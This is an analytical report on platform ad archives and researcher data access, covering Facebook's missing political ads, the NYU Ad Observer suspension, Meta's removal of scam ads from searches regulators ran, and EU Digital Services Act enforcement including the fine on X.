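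Who Targets Me, a British group that tracks online political ads, alerted Facebook early that day. *Facebook promised transparency on political ads*, a CNN story carried by KVIA, reports that the group's researchers noticed searches no longer returned ads they had used in earlier work. Only people who had saved an ad's ID number could still find it. The archive also showed that Prime Minister Boris Johnson's page had spent less than £200 during the campaign, when the true figure was nearer £100,000.

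Reuters' *Thousands of UK political ads went missing from Facebook archive searches* (2019) reported that the fault affected ads from the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the Brexit Party, and some ads in the United States. Facebook restored the British ads within about a day and promised to review how it prevented and announced such failures, but did not explain the cause. It said it had kept the public informed of its progress throughout, which Edelson disputed. Edelson called the archive "a security system for elections" and said that there should be prompt warnings when it fails.

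Without Who Targets Me's saved records, someone looking up Johnson's spending for the first time that morning would have had little reason to doubt the £200. Such records will soon also matter because Facebook removes ads from its archive after seven years. British ads began to expire in late November 2025, according to Who Targets Me's *The disappearing ad library* (2025). On that schedule, the ads from the 2019 campaign will leave the archive permanently in December 2026.

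### The suspension of the NYU researchers

Facebook's archive has never shown the public how advertisers targeted each political ad. To find out, Edelson's group at New York University offered volunteers Ad Observer, a browser extension that copied the ads they saw and Facebook's explanation of why they saw them. About 16,000 people had installed it by August 2021. The group combined their data with Facebook's own on a public website, the Ad Observatory.

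The volunteers' ads also provided a partial check on the archive's completeness. In The Markup's *Facebook vs. Independent Research* (2021), Edelson said that these and other data showed the archive to be about 90% accurate. She described this as the share of undeclared ads that Facebook caught, which is hard to reconcile with the 22% in the audit her team published a few months later. The 90% would be much closer to that audit's 97% if it were a rough estimate of the whole archive's completeness.

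Facebook told the researchers in the summer of 2020 that the extension would break its rules. In October, two weeks before the US presidential election, it formally demanded that they stop within 45 days. It suspended their accounts on August 3, 2021. The Knight First Amendment Institute (2021), whose lawyers represented the researchers, said the suspension came hours after Edelson told Facebook that she and her colleague Damon McCoy were studying disinformation about the January 6 attack on the US Capitol. The timing raises suspicion but doesn't establish a motive, because the dispute was already a year old.

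Clark (2021), in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People’s Privacy*, gave Facebook's reasons. He wrote that the extension evaded Facebook's detection systems and collected usernames, profile links and other data about people who had never installed it or consented. He said Facebook had acted "in line with our privacy program under the FTC Order", referring to its privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Facebook had also offered the researchers targeting data from the 2020 election on its own research platform. They declined the data, which Clark called more comprehensive than their own.

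Edelson replied that the "users" in question were advertisers, whose pages are public. Mozilla's *Why Facebook’s claims about the Ad Observer are wrong* supported her. Mozilla had reviewed the extension twice before recommending it and found that it collected ads and targeting details but no personal posts or information about friends. Mozilla was hardly neutral, since Facebook had disabled one of Mozilla's own browser extensions in 2019, but anyone could check its findings because Ad Observer's code was public.

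The sanction did not fit the privacy argument well. Facebook left the extension running, although it had blocked similar tools in 2019 by changing its code. The researchers instead lost access to the archive's API and to CrowdTangle, Facebook's tool for tracking public posts, because both required a personal Facebook account. The API had supplied most of the Ad Observatory's data, so the site stopped working, as did a private tool the team provided to civil society groups. The researchers had finished collecting the ads for their 2022 audit about six months earlier.

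The FTC replied on August 5. Samuel Levine, acting director of its Bureau of Consumer Protection, wrote to Zuckerberg that the settlement allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. He noted that Facebook had since acknowledged it was inaccurate to suggest otherwise, and he hoped the company was not using privacy "as a pretext to advance other aims". But he also wrote that the FTC does not settle individual disputes between Facebook and others, and Facebook left the accounts suspended.

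The researchers launched another searchable ad database before the 2022 midterm elections, according to NYU Tandon's *Fight over online political ads heats up ahead of US midterms*. By the time WHYY published *How external researchers struggle to understand the ‘black box’ of Facebook*, Edelson had moved to Northeastern University. She and McCoy were still banned and relied on a research partner for data.

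### The data that left out half of US users

Facebook had long pointed academics to data it prepared for them. After long delays, its main project for this, Social Science One, gave researchers figures on how people viewed, clicked and shared web links. On September 10, 2021, five weeks after suspending the NYU team, Facebook admitted that the US figures left out the roughly half of its US users whose political leanings it could not detect. Researchers had worked with the data for about two years, according to The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021).

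Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino discovered the error when he found that Facebook's data for researchers did not match its August report on the most widely viewed posts in the United States. Engadget's *Facebook has been giving misinformation researchers incomplete data* reports that Facebook blamed a technical error, apologised and said corrections would take weeks. Megan Squire, one of 47 people who joined a call with the company, said that every project was at risk and that some were "completely destroyed".

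Giglietto could make the comparison only because Facebook had released overlapping figures, and researchers could not verify the August report either. If the same error had affected both publications, the figures would have matched.

Researchers led by Jennifer Allen had already found a sign of the error when they compared Facebook's link data with a panel of internet users run by Nielsen, an audience measurement company. Facebook's data covered only links that people had shared publicly at least 100 times, so the team applied similar limits to the panel. Fake news then made up 7% of clicks in the panel but 10% in Facebook's data, and the team could not fully explain the gap. Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) reported in an addendum to their paper *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data* that Facebook's figure fell to 7% with the corrected data, matching the panel.

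The error had therefore made Facebook look worse than it was, which is evidence against the suspicion, voiced by at least one researcher, that the company was sabotaging their work. The error still showed that the data needed independent checks. Cody Buntain, one of the affected researchers, said the group "should have demanded more effort to show validity in the data" (quoted in Smith, 2021, *Facebook accidentally gave misinformation about misinformation to researchers*).

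### The end of CrowdTangle

Meta closed CrowdTangle on August 14, 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election, despite pleas from researchers and journalists (Ortutay, 2024, *Meta axes misinformation monitor CrowdTangle despite watchdog warnings ahead of U.S. election*). Meta directed researchers to a replacement, the Meta Content Library, which it had designed to meet new legal requirements and its own privacy standards (Meta, 2024, *CrowdTangle*).

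According to The Washington Times (2024), Meta limited access to CrowdTangle's replacement to people at universities and other non-profit research bodies, which excluded most commercial newsrooms. Proof News and Columbia University's Tow Center jointly investigated the new tool and judged it less transparent and less accessible than CrowdTangle (CJR, *Meta Is Getting Rid of CrowdTangle*). Researchers told Tech Policy Press that they could not follow individual public figures and that download limits kept them from analysing the data with other software.

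Some of these problems have persisted. A Canadian project that monitors news and politics online had collected Facebook posts since early 2022, but lost its coverage the day CrowdTangle closed. *Building a Media Ecosystem Observatory from Scratch* (2025) explained that the Content Library keeps data inside a secure environment that the project's software could not work with.

*Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) describes an obstacle to audits. Its researchers recorded the posts Instagram showed to automated test accounts and looked for them in the Content Library. Meta replaces the original ID numbers of posts and accounts with its own codes, so the researchers could not look up a post by its ID or web address. They had to upload a list of accounts and, where captions could not settle a match, read through an account's whole history to find the post. They could view individual accounts,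 which suggests that Meta has eased one of the 2024 complaints. But the Content Library rules out the check Who Targets Me used in 2019, when it proved that the missing British ads still existed by looking up their ID numbers.

European law now gives qualified researchers a right to platform data, and the European Commission has fined X partly for obstructing their access. Elsewhere, access still depends largely on the companies.

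### A safe harbour for testing AI

Outsiders who test AI models also need accounts, and their tests can look like misuse. If a researcher asks a chatbot how to make a poison to check whether it will answer, the developer may close her account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposed that AI companies voluntarily commit to a legal safe harbour for good-faith, public-interest testing that follows established practices for disclosing security flaws, and a technical safe harbour that protects testers from losing their accounts.

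Longpre and colleagues compared the legal protection to an earlier proposal by Abdo and colleagues for research on platforms. Alex Abdo is the litigation director of the Knight Institute, which asked Facebook for such a safe harbour in 2018. More than 200 researchers backed that request in 2019, but Facebook had still not agreed when it suspended the NYU team. Facebook never took the team to court, so a promise not to sue would not have helped it much. Facebook stopped the work by closing three accounts, which only the technical safe harbour would have prevented.

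Meta and Anthropic already offered some protection for good-faith research in 2024, but each reserved the right to decide what counted as good faith. For Longpre and colleagues, the most important condition of a legal safe harbour was that companies give up this sole discretion. Facebook had used the same discretion in 2021 when it shut out the operators of the Ad Observatory, although it conceded that the project "may be well-intentioned".

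## Meta's removal of scam ads from the searches regulators ran

In 2024 Meta left its Ad Library open to Japanese officials but deleted the scam ads that their searches would have found. Unlike the NYU researchers whom Facebook had shut out, the officials did not know what they were missing. Reuters reported this on December 31, 2025, in an investigation by Jeff Horwitz that drew on internal Meta documents. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints it with earlier Reuters reports on Meta's income from scams.

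### How staff cleaned the searches

In 2024 Facebook and Instagram carried many ads in Japan that promoted fraudulent investments or used fake celebrity endorsements, some of them made with AI. Meta feared that Japan would require it to verify the identity of all advertisers before accepting their ads. Meta had done this for political advertisers since 2018, but most others needed only an account, which anyone could open with an email address or phone number.

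Japanese officials were looking for scams in the Ad Library, whose web portal lists every running ad. Meta staff described these searches as a "simple test" of the company's efforts against scams. They prepared for it in four steps:

1. They identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used most to find fraudulent ads in the library.
2. They ran the same searches repeatedly.
3. They deleted the ads that looked fraudulent, both from the library and from Meta's platforms.
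4. They counted what they still found. Within a few months, they were finding fewer than 100 such ads a week, and then none for four days in a row.

Meta staff wrote that they wanted problematic content to be "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". One memo cited an interview in which Fumiaki Kobayashi, a prominent ruling-party legislator, said fraudulent ads were already decreasing. Japan did not impose the rules Meta had feared, although Reuters did not establish that the cleaner searches were the reason.

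Meta then added the method to a "general global playbook" for dealing with regulators in other markets, including the United States, Europe, India, Australia, Brazil and Thailand. Staff compiled a list of keywords for each country that was "meant to mimic what regulators may search for".

Meta also changed the library to show only active ads by default, so scams it had already taken down no longer appeared in searches. Its systems began to re-screen every ad that a new search returned. An official who searched for "guaranteed profit" would trigger a second check of ads containing that phrase, but scams with different wording would not be rechecked. Managers considered abolishing keyword search but expected regulators to object. Meta told Reuters that it was not considering this.

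### Why real deletions made the test unreliable

The deletions were real enforcement, because people in Japan could no longer see or click on the deleted ads. But the officials were treating their search results as a sample of all the ads on the platform, and Meta had removed scam ads more thoroughly from those results than from the rest of the platform.

Suppose a platform is running 1 million ads, of which 20,000 are scams. An official searches for 50 phrases and finds 2,000 of the scams. She knows from earlier work that her phrases catch about a tenth of all scam ads, so she estimates the total like this:

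- Estimated scam ads = scam ads found ÷ share that the searches usually catch = 2,000 ÷ 0.10 = 20,000

The platform's staff then learn her 50 phrases and delete every scam ad that the phrases return.

| Scam ads in the invented example | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned by the official's searches | 2,000 | 0 | −100% |
| Worded differently | 18,000 | 18,000 | 0% |
| Total | 20,000 | 18,000 | −10% |
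| The official's estimate of the total | 20,000 | 0 | −100% |

She concludes that the scams have gone, but 90% of them are still running. If the staff had instead deleted 2,000 scam ads at random, her searches would have returned about 1,800, and she would have correctly estimated that 18,000 remained. A random sample of 5,000 ads would also have shown the modest improvement, with about 100 scams before the clean-up and 90 after it. This is one argument for unannounced sampling.

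The size of the bias in Japan is unknown because Reuters did not report how many scam ads used other wording. The celebrity names and phrases officials searched for may have covered a large share of the scams. If so, Meta's clean-up would also have made a substantial difference to users.

Police records provide a check independent of the ad library. Japanese police recorded 9,523 cases of social media investment fraud in 2025, up 48.5% from 2024, according to 日本時事新聞's *なりすまし詐欺広告、総務省が大手5社から聞き取り SNS投資詐欺は9月483件まで減少* (2026). Monthly cases peaked at 1,326 in December 2025 and fell to 483 by September 2026.

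The increase in 2025 doesn't prove that scam ads became more common on Meta's platforms. Victims first met the fraudsters through an ad in 3,785 of the year's cases, 884 more than in 2024. Cases that began with a YouTube ad rose by 975, from 49 to 1,024, according to 日本時事新聞's *なりすまし詐欺広告、総務相「自主的な改善を促す」 大手4社は削除実績の開示が不十分* (2026). Cases that began with ads anywhere else, including Facebook and Instagram, therefore fell by a combined 91. Meta may have reduced its share of these cases while scammers moved to YouTube. If so, the improvement did not last on Instagram, where ads led to 567 cases in the first half of 2026, nearly as many as the 617 in all of 2025.

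### Meta's reply

Meta spokesperson Andy Stone told Reuters that removing scam ads from the library was not misleading and that it was "disingenuous" to suggest otherwise. He said staff regularly checked the library for scams because fewer scam ads there meant fewer on the platform. Meta also disputed Reuters' account of the playbook, according to The Blaze.

Stone is right that each deletion removed a scam from the platform as well as the library. But staff concentrated on the terms they expected regulators to use instead of searching the library evenly, so his inference about the platform as a whole does not follow. Staff also described the work as managing the "prevalence perception" of scam ads, which suggests that appearances were at least part of the purpose. Sandeep Abraham, a former Meta fraud investigator, called the result "regulatory theater".

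As separate evidence of progress, Stone said that user reports of scams had fallen by 50% in a year. Removing scam ads from the regulators' searches could explain most of that fall only if those searches covered a large share of the scams. However, Meta compiles the figure itself, and users may stop reporting scams if nothing happens when they do. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about fraudsters who sent users messages.

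Meta also disputed that it had tried to stall or weaken regulation. Stone said verification was "not a silver bullet" and worked best alongside other tools with more impact. He said that by then, 70% of Meta's revenue came from advertisers it considered verified.

### Voluntary verification as a way to buy time

The playbook also described how to delay mandatory verification. A year before an expected rule, staff were to tell the regulator that Meta would introduce voluntary verification, and ask for time to let it work. Six months later, Meta would require verification only from "new and risky" advertisers, to gain more time. If the regulator still insisted on verifying everyone, staff were to "keep engaging with regulator on extension".

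The delay was not for technical reasons, as Meta's staff believed the company could introduce verification in any country in less than six weeks. They also believed that verification reduced scams. They estimated that verifying advertisers worldwide would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of total revenue, or about $7.9 billion based on 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion. Google announced in 2020 that it would gradually verify all advertisers, and said in 2025 that it had verified more than 90% of them.

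Fines concerned Meta much less. In one internal document, the company anticipated penalties of up to $1 billion for scam ads. According to another, from November 2024, it earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads with "higher legal risk", which almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement with regulators. According to the same document, Meta's leaders had decided to act only in response to impending regulation. Stone denied that this was company policy.

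In late 2024, staff considered voluntarily verifying all advertisers. According to a strategy document, announcing this goal would help Meta "better negotiate with lawmakers" and let it "set our own definitions of verification". Staff planned to announce the change in the first half of 2025, but postponed the announcement and then cancelled it. The documents don't include a reason.

Hong Kong's financial regulators considered stricter measures against financial scams but accepted a voluntary "anti-scam charter" that Meta staff helped them draft. In July 2025 a Meta lobbyist told colleagues that Hong Kong had relaxed rules that would have forced the company to verify financial advertisers, and that the final text "does not introduce new commitments or require additional product development".

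The regulators told Reuters that they had no authority to impose verification, so their position was weaker than it appears in this account. Google also signed the charter, and said it did so voluntarily and because it expected customers to benefit. Meta had promised nothing new, but a regulator that counted signatures would still have recorded progress.

### Taiwan's fines, and where the ads went

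A 2023 law in Taiwan required platforms to verify advertisers of financial products. Meta asked for more time to comply and regulators agreed, but in the following months it did not address the problem to their satisfaction. In 2024 they extended the requirement to all advertisers and told Meta it would have to pay $180,000 for every unverified scam ad it ran.

Meta staff calculated that the fines for disobeying would exceed the company's entire profit in Taiwan, making it cheaper to leave the market. Ads that broke Meta's rules on false advertising or banned products brought in about $342 million a year, or 18% of its advertising in Taiwan. Fines for 1,900 unverified scam ads would have equalled that sum. Meta complied and rushed to verify advertisers before the deadline.

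In November 2025, Horwitz tested Meta's controls with ads that promised a 10% weekly return. Meta showed them to more than 20,000 people in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil. Its system would not let him advertise in Taiwan or Singapore, which both require verification.

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs told Reuters that stricter regulation had cut investment scam ads by 96% and ads impersonating other people by 94% within a year. In Meta's own tests, verifying advertisers had a smaller effect, immediately reducing scam ads by up to 29% in the markets that required it. The two results are compatible because the ministry's figures cover only two kinds of scam, over a longer period in which Taiwan also scanned Meta's ads with its own AI system and opened a portal for public complaints. Verification also can't stop every scammer. Meta found that verified advertisers still produced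 half as much problematic advertising as unverified ones.

Some of the scams moved to other countries. An advertiser can choose several countries for one campaign, and Meta's software distributes the ads among them. If Taiwan blocks an unverified advertiser who also chose Malaysia, the software can spend the Taiwanese share of the budget on Malaysian users. Meta's experiments confirmed this. A document from March 2025 noted that the revenue went to "the remaining target countries" and that the harm would move there too. The fall in Taiwan's figures therefore overstates the worldwide reduction in scams, and Meta recovered much of the revenue it would otherwise have lost.

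Taiwan collected only about $590,000 from Meta in 2025, for four violations, so the threat of large fines influenced Meta far more than the fines themselves. Critics doubt that the threat is still credible. In August 2026 Taiwan fined Meta NT$5 million twice in one day for breaching its duties to label AI-generated likenesses in ads and to act on scam ads. Meta responded that it had handled more than 99% of cases within the time limit, according to 三立新聞網's *涉違詐防條例挨罰千萬 Meta：逾99%時限內處置完成*.

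Opposition legislators calculated an average fine of only NT$31,000 per case and urged the ministry to use the legal maximum of NT$100 million. They also said that nine in ten scam ads came from Meta's platforms, 三立新聞網 reported in *詐騙2年狂撈1643億！藍營批Meta賺黑心錢 曝數發部每案「平均罰3.1萬」*. Meta reported removing more than 3.1 million scam ads in Taiwan between January and mid-July 2026, according to 蘇 (2026) in *Meta最新數據公開！2026年主動下架 310萬詐騙廣告*. That number could reflect better detection, more attempted fraud or both.

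### What regulators and courts have done since

Japan still relies mainly on requests. In August 2026, seven ministries and agencies asked Meta and four other companies to strengthen their "voluntary initiatives" against impersonation scams (Digital Agency, *Implementation of a joint request from seven ministries and agencies*, 2026). In November, the communications minister said he would keep encouraging voluntary improvement. His ministry monitors scam ads, with no penalty for companies that give poor answers, and Google, Meta, TikTok and X had not given it adequate figures on the ads they removed.

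The August request asks for more specific figures. By March 16, 2027, the companies are to report how many ads they rejected for failed identity checks, how quickly they answered removal requests and why they refused some of them. Officials would learn more from these figures than from keyword searches, but the companies will compile the figures themselves. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications has reason to check them carefully. In July 2026 it found that Meta and four other companies had left out information that a separate law requires them to publish each year about how they handle harmful content (*Recommendations, etc. Concerning Violations of the Publication Obligations*, 2026).

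Victims of impersonation have had little success in court. Yusaku Maezawa, a Japanese entrepreneur whose likeness scammers had used in ads, sued Meta for a symbolic one yen. The Tokyo District Court ruled against him, although it recognised that the ads infringed his publicity rights (弁護士ドットコムニュース's *前澤友作さん、メタ社への1円訴訟で敗訴…フェイスブック詐欺広告のパブリシティ権侵害は認定*).

In the United States, several plaintiffs have used the leaked documents. California's Santa Clara County cited them when it sued Meta in May 2026 for false advertising and unfair business practices (Insurance Journal's *California County Suing Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026)). The Consumer Federation of America's complaint alleges that Meta removed fraudulent ads from the Ad Library results regulators saw but not from other users' results, according to PPC Land. That goes further than Reuters, which reported that Meta deleted the ads from its platforms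 altogether. In July the Federation and Meta were still disputing whether Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what others post, protects Meta (MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026)).

In June 2026 a federal judge dismissed another suit against Meta, this one over fraudulent property ads on Facebook (MediaPost's *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads* (2026)). A second federal judge dismissed two proposed class actions over investment schemes that had cost investors nearly $30 million, ruling that federal securities law barred the claims (Law360's *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now*). In September the Federal Trade Commission took a first step towards a rule that could require ad platforms to combat fake ads (MediaPost's *FTC Considers Requiring Online Ad Platforms Combat Fake Ads* (2026)).

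Other governments have moved towards Taiwan's approach. Thailand, one of the playbook's markets, has required social media platforms to verify advertisers since November 1, 2026, according to the Thai news site posttoday (2026). Xinhua's *Poland asks EU to fine Meta 250 mln euros over scam ads* (2026) reported that Poland's digital affairs minister asked the European Commission for the €250 million fine on August 27. Two days later, iMagazine's *Wniosek o miliardową karę i nagły zwrot* (2026) reported that Meta was introducing ad verification in Poland. The timing fits the "reactive only" stance Reuters found in the documents, though Polish businesses had also been pressing Meta to act.

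On December 3, 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had neither properly assessed the risk of scam ads nor done enough to reduce it. The risk had remained largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual risk assessments, according to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission named advertiser verification as one possible remedy. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026), and can contest them before the Commission decides. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Based on Meta's 2024 revenue, that would be about $9.9 billion, almost ten times the penalties the company had expected.

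## Europe's mandatory ad archives

In 2019, Facebook and Google gave researchers software access to their European political ads to meet commitments they had made under the EU's voluntary 2018 Code of Practice on Disinformation. Since August 2023, the Digital Services Act (DSA) has required the largest platforms and search engines to keep public archives of all their ads, and the European Commission can fine those that don't comply.

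### What the voluntary code achieved

Under the code, each company decided what its archive would contain. Mozilla's *Full Disclosure* (2024) reports that in 2019 neither Google's interface nor Facebook's showed how advertisers had targeted their ads or how people had responded to them. French officials found that Facebook had removed many ads from its French archive just before the European elections, but the code was voluntary, so they had no power to have the ads restored.

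### What Articles 39 and 40 require

The DSA's strictest rules apply to services that the Commission has designated as very large, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 39 requires each of these services to publish an ad archive on its website or app. The archive must be "searchable and reliable", let users combine several search criteria, and offer an API.

| | Facebook's voluntary archive in 2019 | Article 39 |
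|---|---|---|
| Ads covered | Political and issue ads | All ads |
| Who is behind the ad | A "Paid for by" line | The person or organisation the ad is for, and the payer if different |
| Targeting | Not shown | Main criteria used to include or exclude groups |
| Audience | Age, location and gender, with a range for views | Number of people reached, by member state for targeted groups |
| Cost | A range | Not required |
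| How long entries stay | Seven years | Until one year after the ad last ran |

Most importantly, the archive now covers every ad. An undeclared political ad should stay there for a year after it last ran, so researchers can still find it after the campaign.

The law requires platforms to disclose less about what ads cost, and to keep ads in the archive for less time, than Facebook had offered voluntarily. It also lets platforms withhold some information about ads they removed for being illegal or breaking their own rules.

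Platforms must make "reasonable efforts" to ensure that the information is accurate and complete. *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), in which the European Commission fined X, interprets this as a duty to make reasonable efforts to collect accurate and complete information from advertisers. Under that interpretation, a platform may have met this duty even if an advertiser gave it a false name.

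Article 40 gives researchers two kinds of access. Those studying systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections, can obtain a platform's public data, including posts, without copying it page by page. Researchers who pass a vetting process can also request internal data. This second route has been slow to open. The detailed rules appeared only in July 2025 (European Commission, *Commission adopts delegated act on data access under the Digital Services Act*, 2025), and regulators and platforms were still meeting in May 2026 to prepare for the first requests (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026).

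### The Mozilla and CheckFirst stress test

Between December 2023 and January 2024, Mozilla and CheckFirst tested 12 archives run by 11 companies. They left out Amazon, which a court had temporarily exempted from publishing its archive.

The testers combined Article 39's requirements with Mozilla's 2019 guidelines. This gave them more than 20 criteria, including whether people could use an archive without an account, whether entries named the payer, and whether the API worked consistently.

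To check for missing ads, they captured 100 ads at random on each platform, waited 24 hours and searched the archive for each ad by keyword or advertiser. Mozilla called this an accuracy test, but it measured completeness, as earlier sections use the term.

| Service | Share of sampled ads found in its archive |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn, Snapchat, X, YouTube | 100% |
| AliExpress | 99% |
| Pinterest | 87% |
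| Instagram, TikTok | 83% |
| Bing | About 75% |
| Google Search | 67% |
| Facebook | 65% |
| Apple App Store, Booking.com, Zalando | No reliable figure |

These estimates come from small samples, and the margin of sampling error for Facebook is about nine percentage points in either direction. The testers may also have failed to recognise some ads that were in an archive. Google assembles many search ads from interchangeable texts and images, so the version a user saw may not match the archived one. Some Google ads also take 48 to 72 hours to appear in the archive. On Booking.com, the testers had trouble matching any of their 100 ads because so many entries looked alike.

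An archive could score well on this test and still be of little use. X and AliExpress scored at or near the top, but Mozilla named them the worst examples overall. AliExpress had no API, required an account and blocked the testers for scrolling too fast. Its entries for 65% of the sampled ads lacked targeting criteria or country-by-country figures. X provided only a spreadsheet, which took five to ten minutes to load and linked to the ads instead of showing them.

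Mozilla concluded that "none is a fully-functional ad repository" and said it struggled to name the best one. CheckFirst thought Apple, LinkedIn and TikTok had done slightly better than the rest. It also found that users could reach the archive from the main interface on only five of 14 platforms, counting services such as Facebook and Instagram separately.

Mozilla found progress since 2019. Facebook and Google had added data on targeting and engagement and had kept their older entries. Mozilla could also now test whether Facebook's archive was complete, which it had been unable to do in 2019.

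The testers did not check whether the archives' contents were true, so an entry with a false payer's name would have passed. They also excluded paid posts by influencers, who must declare them themselves. Mozilla cited a separate European Commission survey in which 97% of influencers published commercial content but only 20% systematically disclosed it.

### Why X scored 100% in one test and 58% in another

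In May 2024 Paul Bouchaud, a researcher at the Institut des Systèmes Complexes in Paris, reported a very different result for X. Bouchaud drew 250 ads at random from a record of 31,362 that X had shown to 151 users in France between September 2023 and April 2024, and found only 58% of the sample in X's archive.

A second sample covered 12,175 ads from 20 of the largest advertisers. One advertiser's ads were all missing, so Bouchaud excluded them and found 5,768 of the remaining 11,045 (52%). Including them lowers the share to 47%.

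X objected that the sample was small and covered only one country. Sample size can't explain the result, since the margin of error for 250 random ads is about six percentage points. The objection about coverage is stronger, because archives may be more complete in some countries than in others, but the European Commission found a similar fault in Germany. On May 7, 2024, it searched for one large advertiser and received more than 260 ads. On June 13, it repeated the search for the same period and received none, although some of the ads were less than a year old.

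The two tests' results probably differ because the researchers searched at different times. Mozilla's team searched a day after seeing each ad, while many of Bouchaud's ads were months old. The archive seems to have recorded ads promptly, but some of Bouchaud's could no longer be retrieved because X had since suspended the advertisers or the advertisers had deleted their accounts.

The Commission also suggested that Mozilla's sample was too small, describing it as ten ads shown to one user. Mozilla's own report gives the number as 100. The difference matters when a test finds every ad:

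- Chance of finding all the sampled ads = (1 − share missing)^(number sampled)

If an archive lacks 26% of ads, a researcher who samples ten ads still has a 5% chance of finding all ten in it. With a sample of 100, the chance is 5% even if the archive lacks only 3%. Mozilla's result is therefore fairly strong evidence that X's archive was nearly complete after one day, if the sample was representative.

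For the public, the later losses are more serious. Platforms often suspend advertisers for fraudulent or deceptive ads, so an archive that drops suspended accounts' ads loses many of those most worth investigating. Article 39 requires platforms to keep entries for a year after an ad last ran, partly so that dishonest advertisers can't hide their ads by deleting them.

### The €120 million fine on X

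The Commission opened its case against X on December 18, 2023, issued preliminary findings in July 2024 and fined the company €120 million on December 5, 2025. The fine, the first under the DSA, came just under two years after the case opened.

The Commission's fine consisted of €35 million for the ad archive, €40 million for obstructing researchers, and €45 million for the blue checkmarks that X gave to paying users, which misled people into thinking X had verified those users' identities.

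X's archive was hard to search because users had to specify an advertiser, a single country and a range of dates. They could not search by product, phrase or payer, so they could look up an advertiser they already suspected but could not discover new scams by searching for a phrase such as "guaranteed profit".

Each search also took at least 200 seconds, even when there was nothing to report. X blamed its technical architecture. The Commission's testers found that the user's browser had to send X's server 100 requests, at two-second intervals, to check whether the report was ready. When they sent the 100 requests more quickly, they received the same reports within about 15 seconds. They concluded that X had introduced the delay deliberately.

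The delay made larger studies impractical. Suppose a researcher wants to check 200 advertisers in all 27 member states:

- Reports needed = 200 × 27 = 5,400
- Time at 200 seconds each = 1,080,000 seconds, or 12.5 days
- Time at 15 seconds each = 81,000 seconds, or 22.5 hours

The API, which should have made such work easier, returned an error message even to users who paid $100 a month. CheckFirst reported the problem to X in November 2023 and had received no answer by May 2024. X told the Commission that it had fixed the fault on July 13, 2024, the day after the preliminary findings, but the Commission still could not get access in February 2025. A separate file listing influencers' paid posts had at least 161 million entries, too many for ordinary software to open, because X had repeated each one at least 57 times. An audit firm hired by X had found that the archive complied with the law,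 even though its staff couldn't get the API to work either.

X also restricted researchers' access to data on public posts. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) reports that X approved no applications before January 26, 2024, and had rejected 95.8% of them as of May 2024. It rejected some applicants solely because they were based outside the EU, even though they planned to study risks within it. Those it accepted could collect 1 million posts a month, a tenth of what academics had been allowed when X was still Twitter. X's terms banned researchers from collecting public posts with their own software.

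X argued that Article 39 was vague and that the Commission had never explained how to comply. The Commission had issued no guidelines on how archives should work, although Mozilla had asked for some in 2024. The Commission replied that the law allows but does not require it to issue guidelines, and that waiting for them would have delayed enforcement. But it treated the law's novelty as a mitigating factor when it set the fine.

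The Commission had not published its decision when the Republican-led judiciary committee of the US House of Representatives released it in January 2026. The release let outsiders see how the Commission had weighed Mozilla's and Bouchaud's results, and that it had misstated the size of Mozilla's sample.

### X's appeal and its promised repairs

X, its parent companies and its owner, Elon Musk, challenged the decision in the EU's General Court on February 16, 2026 (heise online, *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations*). In September, the US government applied to intervene on their side (US Department of Justice, *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp*, 2026). The Commission replied that it had a solid case and was ready to defend the fine (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026).

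X had made no material changes to its archive by the day of the fine, more than two years after the duty took effect. It has since promised changes, though it is also appealing. In July 2026 the Commission accepted a plan under which X will speed up searches, publish more information about each ad and provide an API (European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026)). Users will also be able to search by an ad's content and targeting, and see the results on the page, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA*. X also promised researchers free access, quicker decisions and an end to its contractual ban on collecting public posts.

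X has six months, until mid-January 2027, to carry out the plan and must then submit an external audit. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, had advised that the plan was insufficient, mainly because of its audit provisions. The Commission accepted the plan after clarifying several points that X must take into account.

### TikTok's commitments and the cases against Meta

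TikTok avoided a fine over its ad archive by agreeing to change it. In May 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that the archive fell short of the Digital Services Act in key areas (European Interest's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok in breach of the Digital Services Act*). The Commission later accepted TikTok's binding commitments to show each ad in full, as users see it, including the web addresses it links to, and to update the archive more quickly (PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act*).

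Both changes would help investigators. A harmless-looking ad can lead to a fraudulent website, so the link may be the best evidence of a scam. Slow updates may explain some of the 17% of TikTok ads that Mozilla's team could not find after a day.

Meta's archive has attracted less attention from regulators, despite Facebook's score of 65%. In its decision on X, the Commission listed the companies whose archives it was examining, and Meta was not among them. The Commission had opened formal cases against AliExpress, TikTok and X, and had asked Amazon, Apple, Booking.com, Google, Microsoft's Bing and three pornography sites for information.

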